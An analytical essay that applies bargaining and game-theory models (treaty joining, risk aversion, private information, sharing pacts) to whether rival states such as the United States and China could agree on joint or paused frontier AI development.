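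They built the model to test whether a state already inside the treaty would cheat, and then apply it to joining. A leader deciding whether to join compares the treaty with its chances in an open race. They suggest that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. It would not join in their example, where winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of disaster is 10%, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 and the treaty only 1. For the leader to join, the disaster risk would have to be above about 17%, or winning would have to be worth less than about 1.39, with the other value unchanged.

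Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the treaty look somewhat more attractive than it is, since a state would probably rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.2 instead of 0, the limit in their example would drop from 0.74 to 0.70.

### One condition for both models

The two models look different, but the leader's decision about an equal share comes down to the same comparison in each. Let w be the value of winning divided by the value of an equal share, with losing counted as zero. The leader accepts half when

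p(1 − d) ≤ 1/w.

The table applies this to the linear baseline as well, with the last column converting the limit on p into months.

| How the leader values its share | w | Highest p if d = 0 | Highest p if d = 0.1 | Longest lead if d = 0.1 and σ = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra share worth the same | 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2 months |
| Aarne and Petrie's example | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 8 months |
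| By order of magnitude, prize of 100 units | 1.18 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 19 months |
| By order of magnitude, prize of 10,000 units | 1.08 | 0.92 | No limit | No limit |

The answer therefore ranges from a two-month lead to a lead of any size, with the same disaster risk and uncertainty about the race. In the bottom row, a disaster risk of just over 7.5% is enough for a leader that is certain to win to accept half. Moorhouse leaves disaster out, so the two log-utility rows need the added assumption that a disaster leaves each side with 1 unit, as losing does. If a disaster left them with nothing, log utility would make it infinitely bad, and both sides would accept any share, however small, to avoid the slightest risk of it.

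The AI company Anthropic argues that stricter US enforcement of chip controls and measures to stop Chinese developers from copying American models might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. With σ at 12 months, a 12-month lead gives the United States an 84% chance of winning, and a 24-month lead gives it a 98% chance. If there were no risk of disaster, a government that valued each tenfold increase in its winnings equally would accept an equal share of a 10,000-unit prize with a 12-month lead but refuse it with a 24-month lead.

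### How a concession reopens the deal

When the leader refuses an equal treaty, Aarne and Petrie note, the laggard could offer concessions that make cooperation worth more to it. The size of the concession depends on how the leader values shares between a half and the whole. The simplest assumption that fits their numbers is that value rises in a straight line from 0 for no share to 1 for an equal share, and then half as steeply to 1.5 for everything. With d at 10%, the zone is:

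| Win probability p | Leader's minimum share | Most the laggard will let the leader have | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

At p = 0.8 the leader will reject half but accept 58%, and the laggard would let it have as much as 87%. A treaty that allows only equal shares therefore fails, even though more than a quarter of all possible divisions would suit both sides. At p = 0.95 the laggard has to accept 28 points less than an equal share, but it still does better than by racing.

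The laggard could make a concession without accepting a smaller share of the project. It could pay more of the costs or give way on an unrelated dispute. MacAskill's list of what other countries could offer the United States in return for a joint project includes money, skilled researchers and priority access to advanced chips. Offers like these also increase the total to be divided, so they can help even when nobody will renegotiate the shares.

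### What keeps the terms from adjusting

Votes in a joint project are harder to divide than money. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three ways to run such a project: by consensus, by majority with one vote for each state, or with extra votes for larger contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. In a project with only two members, the first two work the same way, because both states must agree to any decision. Weighted votes are hardly more flexible, because giving the leader 58% of the votes does not give it 58% of the control. The leader controls every decision if a simple majority is enough, and the laggard has a veto if decisions need two-thirds.

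The two states can get closer to an intermediate division by letting the leader make some decisions alone and requiring joint consent for others, as MacAskill's plan does. A laggard could make a concession by letting the leader make more of the decisions alone. But a single decision, such as when to deploy a new system, may matter more than all the others together.

Some proposals give rivals equal control from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty to halt dangerous AI development, not to share it. It puts the United States and China on an executive council and gives each a veto over the treaty's technical body, no matter how far ahead one of them is. In one version of Aarne and Petrie's chip agreement, every member of a small group of major powers must sign any change to the rules that the chips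 enforce.

An equal veto over development is worth more to a lagging state than to the leader, because the leader is the one that wants permission to move ahead. Aarne and Petrie expect such a veto to give lagging states leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. A leader might therefore accept an equal share of the profits but reject an equal veto.

Domestic politics can rule out terms that both governments would otherwise prefer to a race. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by Friedman, makes this objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an American–Chinese agreement to pause frontier development. The plan would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman thinks these concessions are the most likely to make Washington reject the plan, and that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American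 advantage as containment. This is one commentator's opinion, but such limits could eliminate the zone. At p = 0.8 in the last table, the zone runs from 0.58 to 0.87. If no government in Beijing could survive accepting less than 45%, the upper end would fall to 0.55, below the lower end, and the zone would disappear. Fearon calls issues limited in this way "effectively indivisible".

States can still reach an agreement over a prize that cannot be divided. Fearon mentions that they could take turns or choose at random. In Aarne and Petrie's example with p = 0.8, the two sides could draw lots for sole command of the project, with an 80% chance for the leader. The draw would be worth 1.2 to the leader and 0.3 to the laggard, against 1.08 and 0.27 from racing, because it carries the same odds without the added risk of disaster. But the loser of the draw would have to hand over command. Powell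 (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, concludes from cases like this that indivisible stakes are not a separate cause of war. If fighting is costly, there are always agreements that both sides prefer to fighting, but the sides lack a way to bind themselves to one.

Terms can also adjust too readily to differences in strength. Members of Intelsat, the satellite organisation described in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, had voting rights based on how much they used the system. Shares of control also follow strength in Gan's pause. In the scenario behind Plan A, a training practice would be banned if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", thought it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this arrangement only lets the two powers use force on each other with better information.

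A leader can sign more easily if shares are based on power. But to provide the insurance that made the deal attractive in Moorhouse's model, the shares have to match each state's odds at signing and then stay fixed. If two states started with even odds and their shares tracked their capabilities until one dominated, that state would end up with everything and the other with nothing, just as if they had raced.

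*Thoughts on AGI and world government* recommends a compromise in which each member has fixed voting power under an interim arrangement that expires. Moorhouse considers a similar compromise, in which a first deal covers only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. He points out that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth to them. A time limit makes signing less risky, but whoever is stronger at the renewal will get better terms, and both sides may race to be in that position.

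### Are states averse to this kind of risk?

A state with a long lead will accept an equal share only if it dislikes gambling with its position. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that states do, on the grounds that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to them than a 20% chance of all of it. That is plausible, but log utility implies a much stronger dislike of risk. Under it, a state with a 20% chance of winning 10,000 units would settle for a guaranteed 6, less than a thousandth of the prize. It is hard to imagine any government accepting that. With Aarne and Petrie's value of 1.5, which implies a milder dislike of risk, the equal treaty fails at a much smaller lead.

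A state may also care less about what it holds than about how it compares with its rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a geopolitical race in which each side's security is its own capability minus ψ times its opponent's, where ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. Its reasoning is that domination by an opponent is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a prospective one. If shares of the prize stand in for capability and a disaster leaves both sides with zero, the linear baseline's width of d becomes

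d × (1 − ψ) ÷ (1 + ψ).

With d at 0.2 and ψ at 0.5, the zone is only 0.07 wide, and it closes at ψ = 1, when each side dislikes its rival's gain as much as it enjoys its own. The win probability doesn't appear in this formula either, so this kind of rivalry shrinks the zone by the same proportion whether the two states are level or far apart. That makes it a different obstacle from a long lead. The extreme case is hard to believe, though, because a state with ψ = 1 would consider mutual ruin no worse than parity.

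Some governments might even like the gamble. Suppose value rose with the square of the share, so that winning everything was worth four times as much as winning half. With no disaster risk, two states at even odds would each demand at least 71%. With d at 0.2, each would still demand 63%, so no division would satisfy both. If p rose to 0.99 with d still at 0.2, the leader would demand 89% and the laggard 9%, leaving a narrow range of divisions that both would accept. For states that enjoy risk, a longer lead therefore makes a division easier to find, because the outcome of the race is less uncertain. The division would not be equal, because at this level of disaster risk the leader would refuse half at any p above about 0.31.

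## How does uncertainty about the lead open or close the range?

Doubt about who would win gives a risk-averse government a reason to sign. But "uncertainty about the lead" can mean three different things, and only one of them reliably makes the leader less demanding. The first is shared uncertainty, where both sides agree that the outcome is open. The second is conflicting estimates, where they disagree about the odds. The third is *private information*, facts about a side's own strength that the other side can't see. Private information is one cause of conflicting estimates, and it also gives each side a reason to mislead the other.

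### When both sides are equally unsure

Suppose both governments estimate the lead at six months and agree on σ, the standard deviation of that estimate. The table combines the win-probability formula with the zone of agreement for log utility, assuming a prize of 10,000 units and no disaster risk. It also shows the linear baseline with d at 0.2 for comparison.

| σ | Leader's chance, p | Leader's minimum share, log utility | Width, log utility | Leader's minimum share, linear | Width, linear |
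|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 6 months | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 12 months | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 24 months | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

A leader with log utility demands 81% if it knows its lead to within 3 months, and 23% if it knows it only to within 6 months. The leader's demand also falls in the linear baseline, but there the zone shifts without changing width, as before. Shared uncertainty therefore widens the zone only if the two states dislike risk or if it changes the danger of racing.

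This kind of uncertainty tends to shrink as a technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough that the United States could forecast how long the remaining work would take. It then raised spending steeply and devoted a smaller share of the effort to safety.

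### Uncertainty also makes haste less rewarding

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues find a benefit of uncertainty that doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. They model a pause in the development of superintelligence, not a joint project. Two states each choose to pause or race. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W (where W is the winner's advantage), and a catastrophe costs both states C. The capability gap is Δ, and the odds of winning follow the logistic curve introduced earlier.

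They map the capability gap against the cost of catastrophe and find four regions. In *Safe Harmony* both states pause. In *Preemption* both race. In *Trust* each will pause if it expects the other to, but will race if it doesn't. In *Subversion* the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The formulas in their appendix give these boundaries when the winner takes everything (W = 1):

| Gap Δ | σ | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
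|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | none | above 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | C below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | C below 0.7 | none | 0.7 to 1.6 | above 1.6 |

Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly halves how bad a catastrophe must be for a mutual pause to hold. Two evenly matched states can sustain a pause if a catastrophe is at least 0.8 times as bad as a safe win is good, down from 1.6 times. This is because racing improves a state's chance of winning less when the outcome is noisier. If an evenly matched rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% when σ is 0.1, but only to 68% when σ is 0.2.

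At a gap of 0.2, the laggard blocks the pause. The leader would pause at a lower cost of catastrophe, but the laggard expects to lose under a pause and would get nothing if it lost. If the loser in a safe outcome kept 30% of the winner's payoff (W = 0.7), the laggard would pause at a cost of 2.2 instead of 3.6, with σ at 0.1. A joint project that promised the laggard a share might have a similar effect, though the model doesn't include such a promise.

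Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built at all. That is an odd reading of their formula, because one of the two states always wins in it. It is easier to understand σ as luck in the race. They leave uncertainty about the size of the gap to future work, but conjecture that it would also make a pause easier to sustain.

### When each side thinks it is the favourite

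Now let the two sides disagree. Write p for the leader's estimate of its own chance of winning and q for the laggard's estimate of its own. In the linear baseline the leader demands p(1 − d) and the laggard demands q(1 − d). Both demands fit inside the prize only if

(p + q)(1 − d) ≤ 1,

and the width of the zone is 1 − (p + q)(1 − d). When the estimates agree, p and q add up to 1 and the width is d, as before. With d at 0.2, estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 leave a zone only 0.04 wide. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.4 leave none, since the two sides together demand 104% of the prize.

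The more dangerous both governments think racing is, the more they can disagree about who would win and still reach a deal. Their estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to at most 1 ÷ (1 − d), which is 1.05 if d is 5%, 1.25 if it is 20%, and 2 if it is 50%. At a 50% risk, two governments that were each certain of victory could still just agree on an equal split.

The two sides don't have to disagree about the size of the lead. In the earlier example both put it at six months, but the leader's analysts thought the race more predictable (σ = 6 months) than the laggard's did (σ = 24 months). With d at 0.2, the width of the zone depends on the lead they agree on:

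| Agreed lead | Leader's estimate of its chance | Laggard's estimate of its chance | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 months | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 6 months | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 12 months | 0.98 | 0.31 | none |
| 18 months | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 24 months | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The zone closes at a lead of around a year and opens again beyond it. When the two states are level, predictability favours neither, so there is nothing to disagree about. When the lead is very long, even the optimistic laggard concedes that it would probably lose. The disagreement matters most in between, where the leader already feels safe and the laggard still has hope. If instead the leader expected surprises and the laggard expected none, the zone at a six-month lead would be 0.39 wide.

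Conflicting estimates do much less harm when both sides strongly dislike risk. With log utility and a prize of 10,000 units, two sides that each put their own chance of winning at 90% would each demand at least 40% of the prize, leaving a fifth to bargain over. The bargaining range disappears only when both put their chances above about 92%. But log utility probably overstates how much governments dislike risk, so this result is a weak basis for expecting a range to exist.

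### Where conflicting estimates come from

Fearon considers three reasons why governments might disagree about a potential war. Leaders may let emotion or patriotism distort their judgement. Analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because the problem is too complex for them. Or each side may know things that the other doesn't. He accepts only the last of these, private information, as consistent with fully rational governments, because he holds that rational people with the same information should arrive at the same odds.

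The second reason deserves more weight for AI than he gives it. No state has run this race before, so two honest analysts could look at the same chips, models and budgets and disagree about what they imply. Sharing information wouldn't settle that kind of dispute, but a joint forecast or a test agreed in advance might.

Fearon uses the 1904 war between Japan and Russia as his example of a disagreement based on private information. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance if it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" meant 90%, the two estimates added up to 140%, and a settlement would have suited both sides only if the war's combined costs were at least 40% of what was at stake. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. Japan made repeated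 offers in 1903, but Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan would have to settle for less.

### Why neither side simply reveals its strength

Both governments would have gained if Russia had known what Japan knew. But a side that wants better terms has reason to exaggerate its strength, so the other side discounts what it hears. If a laggard could get a bigger share just by announcing a secret breakthrough, it would announce one whether or not it had one, and the leader would learn nothing. When Russia warned in July 1914 that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, the German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

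A side may also hide its strength, because revealing a plan or method helps the rival counter it. Fearon gives this as the likely reason states rarely publish their war plans. AI developers face the same choice, since a laboratory can keep its best model unreleased, and a rival may learn which line of research to copy by seeing what the model can do.

A signal such as mobilising troops or building weapons is more believable if a weaker state couldn't or wouldn't send it. In an AI race, the equivalent might be a very large data centre or a public demonstration. But such signals can themselves start a fight, because a state proves its resolve by taking a real risk.

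### Why bargaining can fail when a deal exists

Economists have shown that hidden information can make bargaining fail under any procedure. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, study a seller with one object and one possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and either might value it more. They prove that if both traders act in their own interests, both can refuse to trade, and no outsider subsidises the deal, then no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more.

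Suppose the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best possible procedure, the object changes hands only if the buyer values it at least 0.25 more than the seller does. In one procedure that achieves this, both name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the object at 0.40 will ask for 0.52, and a buyer who values it at 0.60 will offer 0.48, so they don't trade, even though any price between 0.40 and 0.60 would have suited both. With valuations spread this way, 44% of the deals that would benefit both sides fall through.

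The theorem doesn't carry over directly to an AI race. It requires doubt about whether any deal would benefit both traders, whereas two states that agree racing is dangerous know that some division would leave them both better off than racing. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay adapt the method to states that can walk out and fight at any point. They find that the outcome depends on which facts the states hide.

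If the odds of winning are public and only each state's cost of fighting is private, the states can avoid war by dividing the prize in proportion to the odds. The same split works in the linear baseline if the two sides agree on p but have different private views about d. The leader gets p, which is at least p(1 − d) whatever it believes d to be, and the laggard gets 1 − p. Two governments can therefore disagree about how dangerous AI is and still have terms that suit both.

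The problem is worse when each side's strength is hidden from the other. Fey and Ramsay prove that if the cost of fighting is low enough, no procedure with voluntary agreements can rule out war. Their threshold is a version of the condition for conflicting estimates. It uses the chance of victory that each side would give itself if it were as strong as it could be. Some risk of war is unavoidable if the sum of these two chances exceeds 1 by more than the combined cost of fighting.

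Here is an invented example for an AI race with d at 0.2. Each state has an even chance of having made a secret advance, and knows only about its own. The leader's chance of winning is:

| | Laggard has an advance | Laggard has none |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader has an advance** | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| **Leader has none** | 0.40 | 0.70 |

If both sides knew all the facts, the zone would be 0.20 wide in every cell. But a leader with an advance puts its chance at 0.84 and demands 67.2%, while a laggard with an advance puts its own at 0.45 and demands 36%. A procedure that always ends in agreement can't give a smaller share to a leader without an advance, because that leader could negotiate as though it had one and no race would expose the bluff. The terms would therefore have to satisfy the strongest version of each side at once, which is impossible because those two demands total 103.2%.

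Agreeing to an offer also reveals weakness. Suppose a mediator proposes 64% for the leader and 36% for the laggard, and both must answer at the same moment. The deal goes ahead only if both accept, and a leader with an advance will refuse. A laggard with an advance should therefore assume that the leader has none. It would beat such a leader 60% of the time, so it should demand 48%, and it refuses the 36% that would otherwise seem just enough. The deal succeeds only if neither side has an advance, which is one case in four.

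An outside contribution could solve the problem in both examples. The buyer and seller would need a subsidy worth a sixth of the object's highest possible value. In the AI example, the shortfall is 3.2% of the prize. Countries that would suffer from a race could cover it with money, chips or concessions on other issues, if they trusted the project enough to contribute.

### What disclosure does

These impossibility results apply to claims that a state could make whether or not they were true, but not to evidence that only a strong state could produce. If inspectors could confirm a secret advance without revealing how it worked, both sides could bargain over the true odds. Refusing inspection would then suggest weakness, although a strong state might also refuse for fear of theft.

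But disclosure changes how the two sides race if the talks fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology, each trading safety for performance. They compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. If the states learn that they are far apart in capability, they compete less, because the laggard sees little to gain from reducing safety. If they learn that they are close, both may cut safety drastically.

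Which effect is stronger on average depends on how decisive the race is. In the researchers' main numerical example, public information is safer up to a decisiveness of 6 and more dangerous above it. Decisiveness is the inverse of σ in the model of the pause, so that model's σ values of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to a decisiveness of 10 and 5. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2, which makes a pause easier to sustain, could therefore also make disclosure safer than secrecy. The researchers conclude that openness suits early research and new fields, and that secrecy is safer near the finish, when a small advantage settles the outcome.

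They illustrate the argument with four historical cases. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Honest disclosure might have prevented that race. Disclosure had the opposite effect in the case of Sputnik, which revealed a close rival and led Washington to give its own neglected satellite programme priority at once. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals, while most states that openly lag behind the nuclear powers have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of competing. The cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and each has other explanations.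 South Africa, for instance, hardly had a close competitor.

This model doesn't allow for an agreement, and adding that possibility makes disclosure look better. Suppose the leader's estimate is 0.9, the laggard's is 0.4 and d is 0.2, so there is no zone. If inspections then show that the leader's chance is 0.75, the laggard has less reason to be reckless, d falls to 0.1, and a zone 0.1 wide opens. If they show instead that the two are level, d may rise to 0.3, and the zone is then 0.3 wide because racing has become worse. Finding that the two are level therefore makes a deal more valuable but also makes failing to reach one more dangerous, which is a reason to agree on the outline of the terms before the inspectors report.

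### Terms that depend on whose forecast proves right

Two sides that disagree about the odds may both prefer a bet to an even split. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider two people who will share a machine that acts for both of them. Alice is 90% sure that a cake will turn out to be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. An even split gives each of them 20. If the machine instead gives all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

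Their general result concerns *Pareto-optimal* policies, meaning those where no alternative would make one person better off without making the other worse off. When the two people start with different beliefs, such a policy has to adjust the weight it gives each person's interests, multiplying the starting weight by the probability that person had assigned to what then happened. Suppose the weights start equal, and a leader gave an event a 90% chance while a laggard gave it 30%. The ratio becomes 3 to 1 in the leader's favour if the event happens, and 7 to 1 in the laggard's favour if it doesn't.

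A bet of this kind can rescue the deal with estimates of 0.9 and 0.4. The two states can't bet on who would have won the race, because a joint project means that nobody finds out. They need something observable that both consider a good guide. Suppose they agree to an audit of both programmes after signing, and agree that the leader would win 95% of the time if the audit finds a long lead and 45% of the time if it doesn't. The leader puts the chance of a long lead at 90% and the laggard puts it at 30%, which is exactly what produces their conflicting estimates. They could then sign these terms:

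| Result of the audit | Leader's share | Zone of agreement for the leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| No long lead | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 |

Under these terms, the leader expects 82% of the project and demands 72%, while the laggard expects 42% and demands 32%. No fixed split could satisfy both, but they can sign these terms without either one admitting that its forecast is wrong. The share set for each result also lies inside the zone for that result, so the side whose forecast proves wrong would still rather stay in the project than race.

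The theorem doesn't guarantee that last property, which comes from how these shares were chosen. Critch and Russell treat the policy as settled once the two people adopt it, so their best policy may leave the loser with almost nothing, as it does with the cake. A state in that position would withdraw. They also assume that each party already knows what the other believes and that neither wishes to change its mind. This doesn't hold for governments with secrets, because a leader's eager offer to bet on a long lead is evidence that it has one. A bet also needs someone to judge who won, and two states that couldn't trust an inspection before signing would have no better reason to trust an audit afterwards.

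### Climate treaties signed before the gains are known

Climate economists have studied whether it helps to negotiate before anyone knows who will gain. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) models three countries with equal costs of cutting emissions but different benefits. All three join if they negotiate before learning which of them will benefit most, but at most two join if they negotiate afterwards. The countries form coalitions more easily before the scientific uncertainty is resolved because they are more alike then, so better science can leave the world worse off.

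This argument assumes that countries are risk-neutral, whereas Moorhouse's argument for early agreements on AI relies on a dislike of risk. Early negotiation works because each country expects an equal gain from the treaty. If they negotiate later, the country with the least to gain prefers to stay out and benefit from the others' cuts without making its own.

The result is fragile. Finus and Pintassilgo's *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* extends the model to any number of countries and finds that, with four or more, early negotiation produces a coalition of three and late negotiation a coalition of two. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* also moves from three countries to many, but finds no significant difference between negotiating early and late.

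Payments between members matter more. Finus and Pintassilgo add transfers that give each member what it would get by leaving, plus part of the surplus. With these transfers, all members in the three-country case join even after they learn who gains, and with ten or more countries, learning first gives the better result. This matches the linear baseline, in which news about p changes the terms but doesn't narrow the zone. A veil of ignorance is most useful to negotiators who can't adjust the shares later.

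These are models rather than records of real treaties, and the climate problem they describe is only partly like an AI race. A country outside a climate treaty benefits from the members' emissions cuts, but a state outside an AI project may fall under the power of those inside it. An AI laggard should therefore be more eager to join than a climate free-rider, and a leader should be less willing to let it in.

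Finus and Pintassilgo find that learning early hurts when the uncertainty is about which countries will benefit. When it is about how large the benefits are for everyone, learning doesn't shrink the coalition, and it leads to better decisions. The nearest equivalent to this distinction in an AI race is between p, which determines who gains from racing, and d, the danger both sides face. If the parallel holds, rivals who are afraid to compare their capabilities could still study the risk of disaster together, since evidence that racing is more dangerous than they thought would lower both sides' demands.

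## Why might a deal be possible only at a middle-sized gap?

Most of the obstacles so far arise when the leader is too far ahead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, finds that a laggard can also be too close. In its model, when the stakes are high, rivals can sometimes avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard just behind would rather try to overtake, and a leader far ahead would rather not compensate its rival for holding back. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

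In the model, the deal is a sharing pact, not a joint project. The leader keeps its own programme and expects to build the most powerful AI alone. The laggard stops its research and receives discoveries that the leader made some time ago.

### The race and the pact

Each state has a stock of AI discoveries, and the gap is the number of discoveries by which the leader is ahead. Every period has four steps:

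1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. With probability ϕ it also causes an accident, which costs both states λ.
3. If a discovery advances the frontier, it produces transformative AI with probability θ, and the game ends.
4. Otherwise, the state that is ahead decides how many discoveries to share with the other.

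*Transformative AI* means a breakthrough that permanently changes the strategic situation. Nobody knows how many discoveries it will take. Each discovery has the same chance, θ, of being the breakthrough, so the expected number still needed doesn't fall as the leader advances. An "accident" can be a design failure, misuse by others or a destabilising effect on international security. The laggard faces no accident risk from discoveries the leader has already tried out.

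An ordinary discovery yields a benefit in every later period, worth α/2 to each state if both hold it and α to the leader if only the leader does. The state that reaches transformative AI gains τ in every later period, and the other state loses κ. Both states value a payoff one period away at δ times what it would be worth now.

Under the pact, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays constant. The leader keeps the discovery that produces transformative AI to itself. If the laggard does any research, or the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, both states race permanently, a strategy game theorists call a *grim trigger*. No court enforces the pact, so it lasts only if each state always prefers keeping it to racing.

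Both states can gain from the pact. The leader no longer risks being overtaken, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and only one programme can cause accidents. But the threat behind the pact is so severe that, after a single breach, both states might prefer to forgive and start again. A state that expected forgiveness would have less reason to comply.

### When the laggard is too far behind to race

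Stafford and Trager's *Hopeless Laggard effect* is the idea that a large enough gap prevents a race. The laggard may drop out without being offered anything, because further research is no longer worthwhile. Or it may be willing to continue, but the leader shares technology to avoid the accidents that a second programme would cause.

The paper's first proposition is that this effect holds if and only if the benefit of an ordinary discovery, α, is below a threshold. Above that threshold, a laggard with no hope of reaching transformative AI first still does research for the income from ordinary discoveries, and a leader that is far ahead won't pay it to stop.

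The paper's main example sets δ at 0.95, ν at 0.4, θ at 0.1 and λϕ, the expected cost of accidents from one programme, at 0.25. An income of 1 in every later period is then worth 19 today. For a hopeless laggard, a period of research brings an expected 0.4 × α/2 × 19 = 3.8α and costs 1.25, including accidents. The laggard therefore continues its research if α is above a threshold of about 0.33.

A leader very far ahead gains sole use of just one extra discovery by withholding one, because the laggard gains discoveries at the same average rate whether it receives them or makes its own. That sole use is worth α/2 per period, but the leader would lose 0.25 per period to the laggard's accidents. The leader therefore keeps sharing only if α is at most 0.5, the threshold in this example.

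AI already earns money well short of any transformative breakthrough, so a large lead may not be enough to make a laggard give up.

### When the gap has to be neither small nor large

If ordinary discoveries are worth more than the threshold, a deal may still be possible at a middle-sized gap. Stafford and Trager call this the *Goldilocks effect*. Their second proposition gives conditions that together are sufficient for it:

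- Discoveries are frequent enough (high ν).
- The benefit of an ordinary discovery is in a middle range, at or above the Hopeless Laggard threshold.
- Any one discovery is unlikely to produce transformative AI (low θ).
- The stakes of the race, τ + κ, are high enough.

They derived this proposition partly from numerical computation, so it has less behind it than a full proof.

In the main example α is 0.9, τ is 1 and κ is 4. The leader makes a discovery every 2.5 periods on average, and one new discovery in ten produces transformative AI. The table below shows the model's results for these values. Gains are in units of one period's research cost, and a state with a negative gain breaks the pact.

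| Gap | Leader's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the pact | Leader's gain from keeping the pact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | −4.1 | 3.3 | Laggard defects |
| 2 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 0.8 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | 0.83 | 5.8 | −0.5 | Leader defects |
| 4 | 0.88 | 7.8 | −1.3 | Leader defects |

The pact is worth −2.4 to the laggard at every gap, so the laggard would be better off if all AI development stopped. Under the pact, it gains a stream of useful technology but is certain to lose the final race. A laggard one discovery behind races because it expects 1.7 from racing, but a laggard two behind expects −4.7 and accepts the pact as the smaller loss.

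The leader is tempted to stop sharing just after it makes a discovery. If it shares an older discovery, it gives up α/2 in every period from then on, a loss worth 9. With a gap of 1 or 2, the leader accepts this loss to avoid a race it might lose, but with a gap of 3, it does slightly better by keeping everything and racing with a lead of 4.

These gaps have no fixed length in months. A gap of 2 is about five periods of the leader's work, which is five months if a period is a month and five years if it is a year. Only one gap is workable partly because gaps are counted in whole discoveries. Stafford and Trager mention other values for which the workable range includes several gaps, and some for which even a gap of 1 is enough.

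### Why higher stakes can help

If κ falls from 4 to 1, so that losing the race does less harm, no deal is possible at any gap. The laggard would now always accept the pact, but the leader would always break it because it no longer has enough to fear from a race.

| Cost of losing, κ | Smallest gap the laggard accepts | Largest gap the leader accepts | Gaps that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | None |
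| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |

A higher κ doesn't affect what the leader gets from the pact, since under the pact it always wins. It only makes racing worse, so the leader will keep sharing at a larger gap. The same change makes the laggard more reluctant, because the pact condemns it to lose κ. But a laggard far enough behind would almost certainly lose κ anyway, so there is always some gap at which it accepts. As κ rises from 1 to 4, the leader's limit moves out faster than the laggard's, and the two ranges begin to overlap. (The pattern has a break at κ = 3, where the leader falls just short of accepting a gap of 2 and no whole number works.)

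Higher stakes therefore move the window towards larger leads, which can rule out a deal as well as make one possible. Two states with a gap of 2 can keep the pact when κ is 4, but the laggard races when κ is 10.

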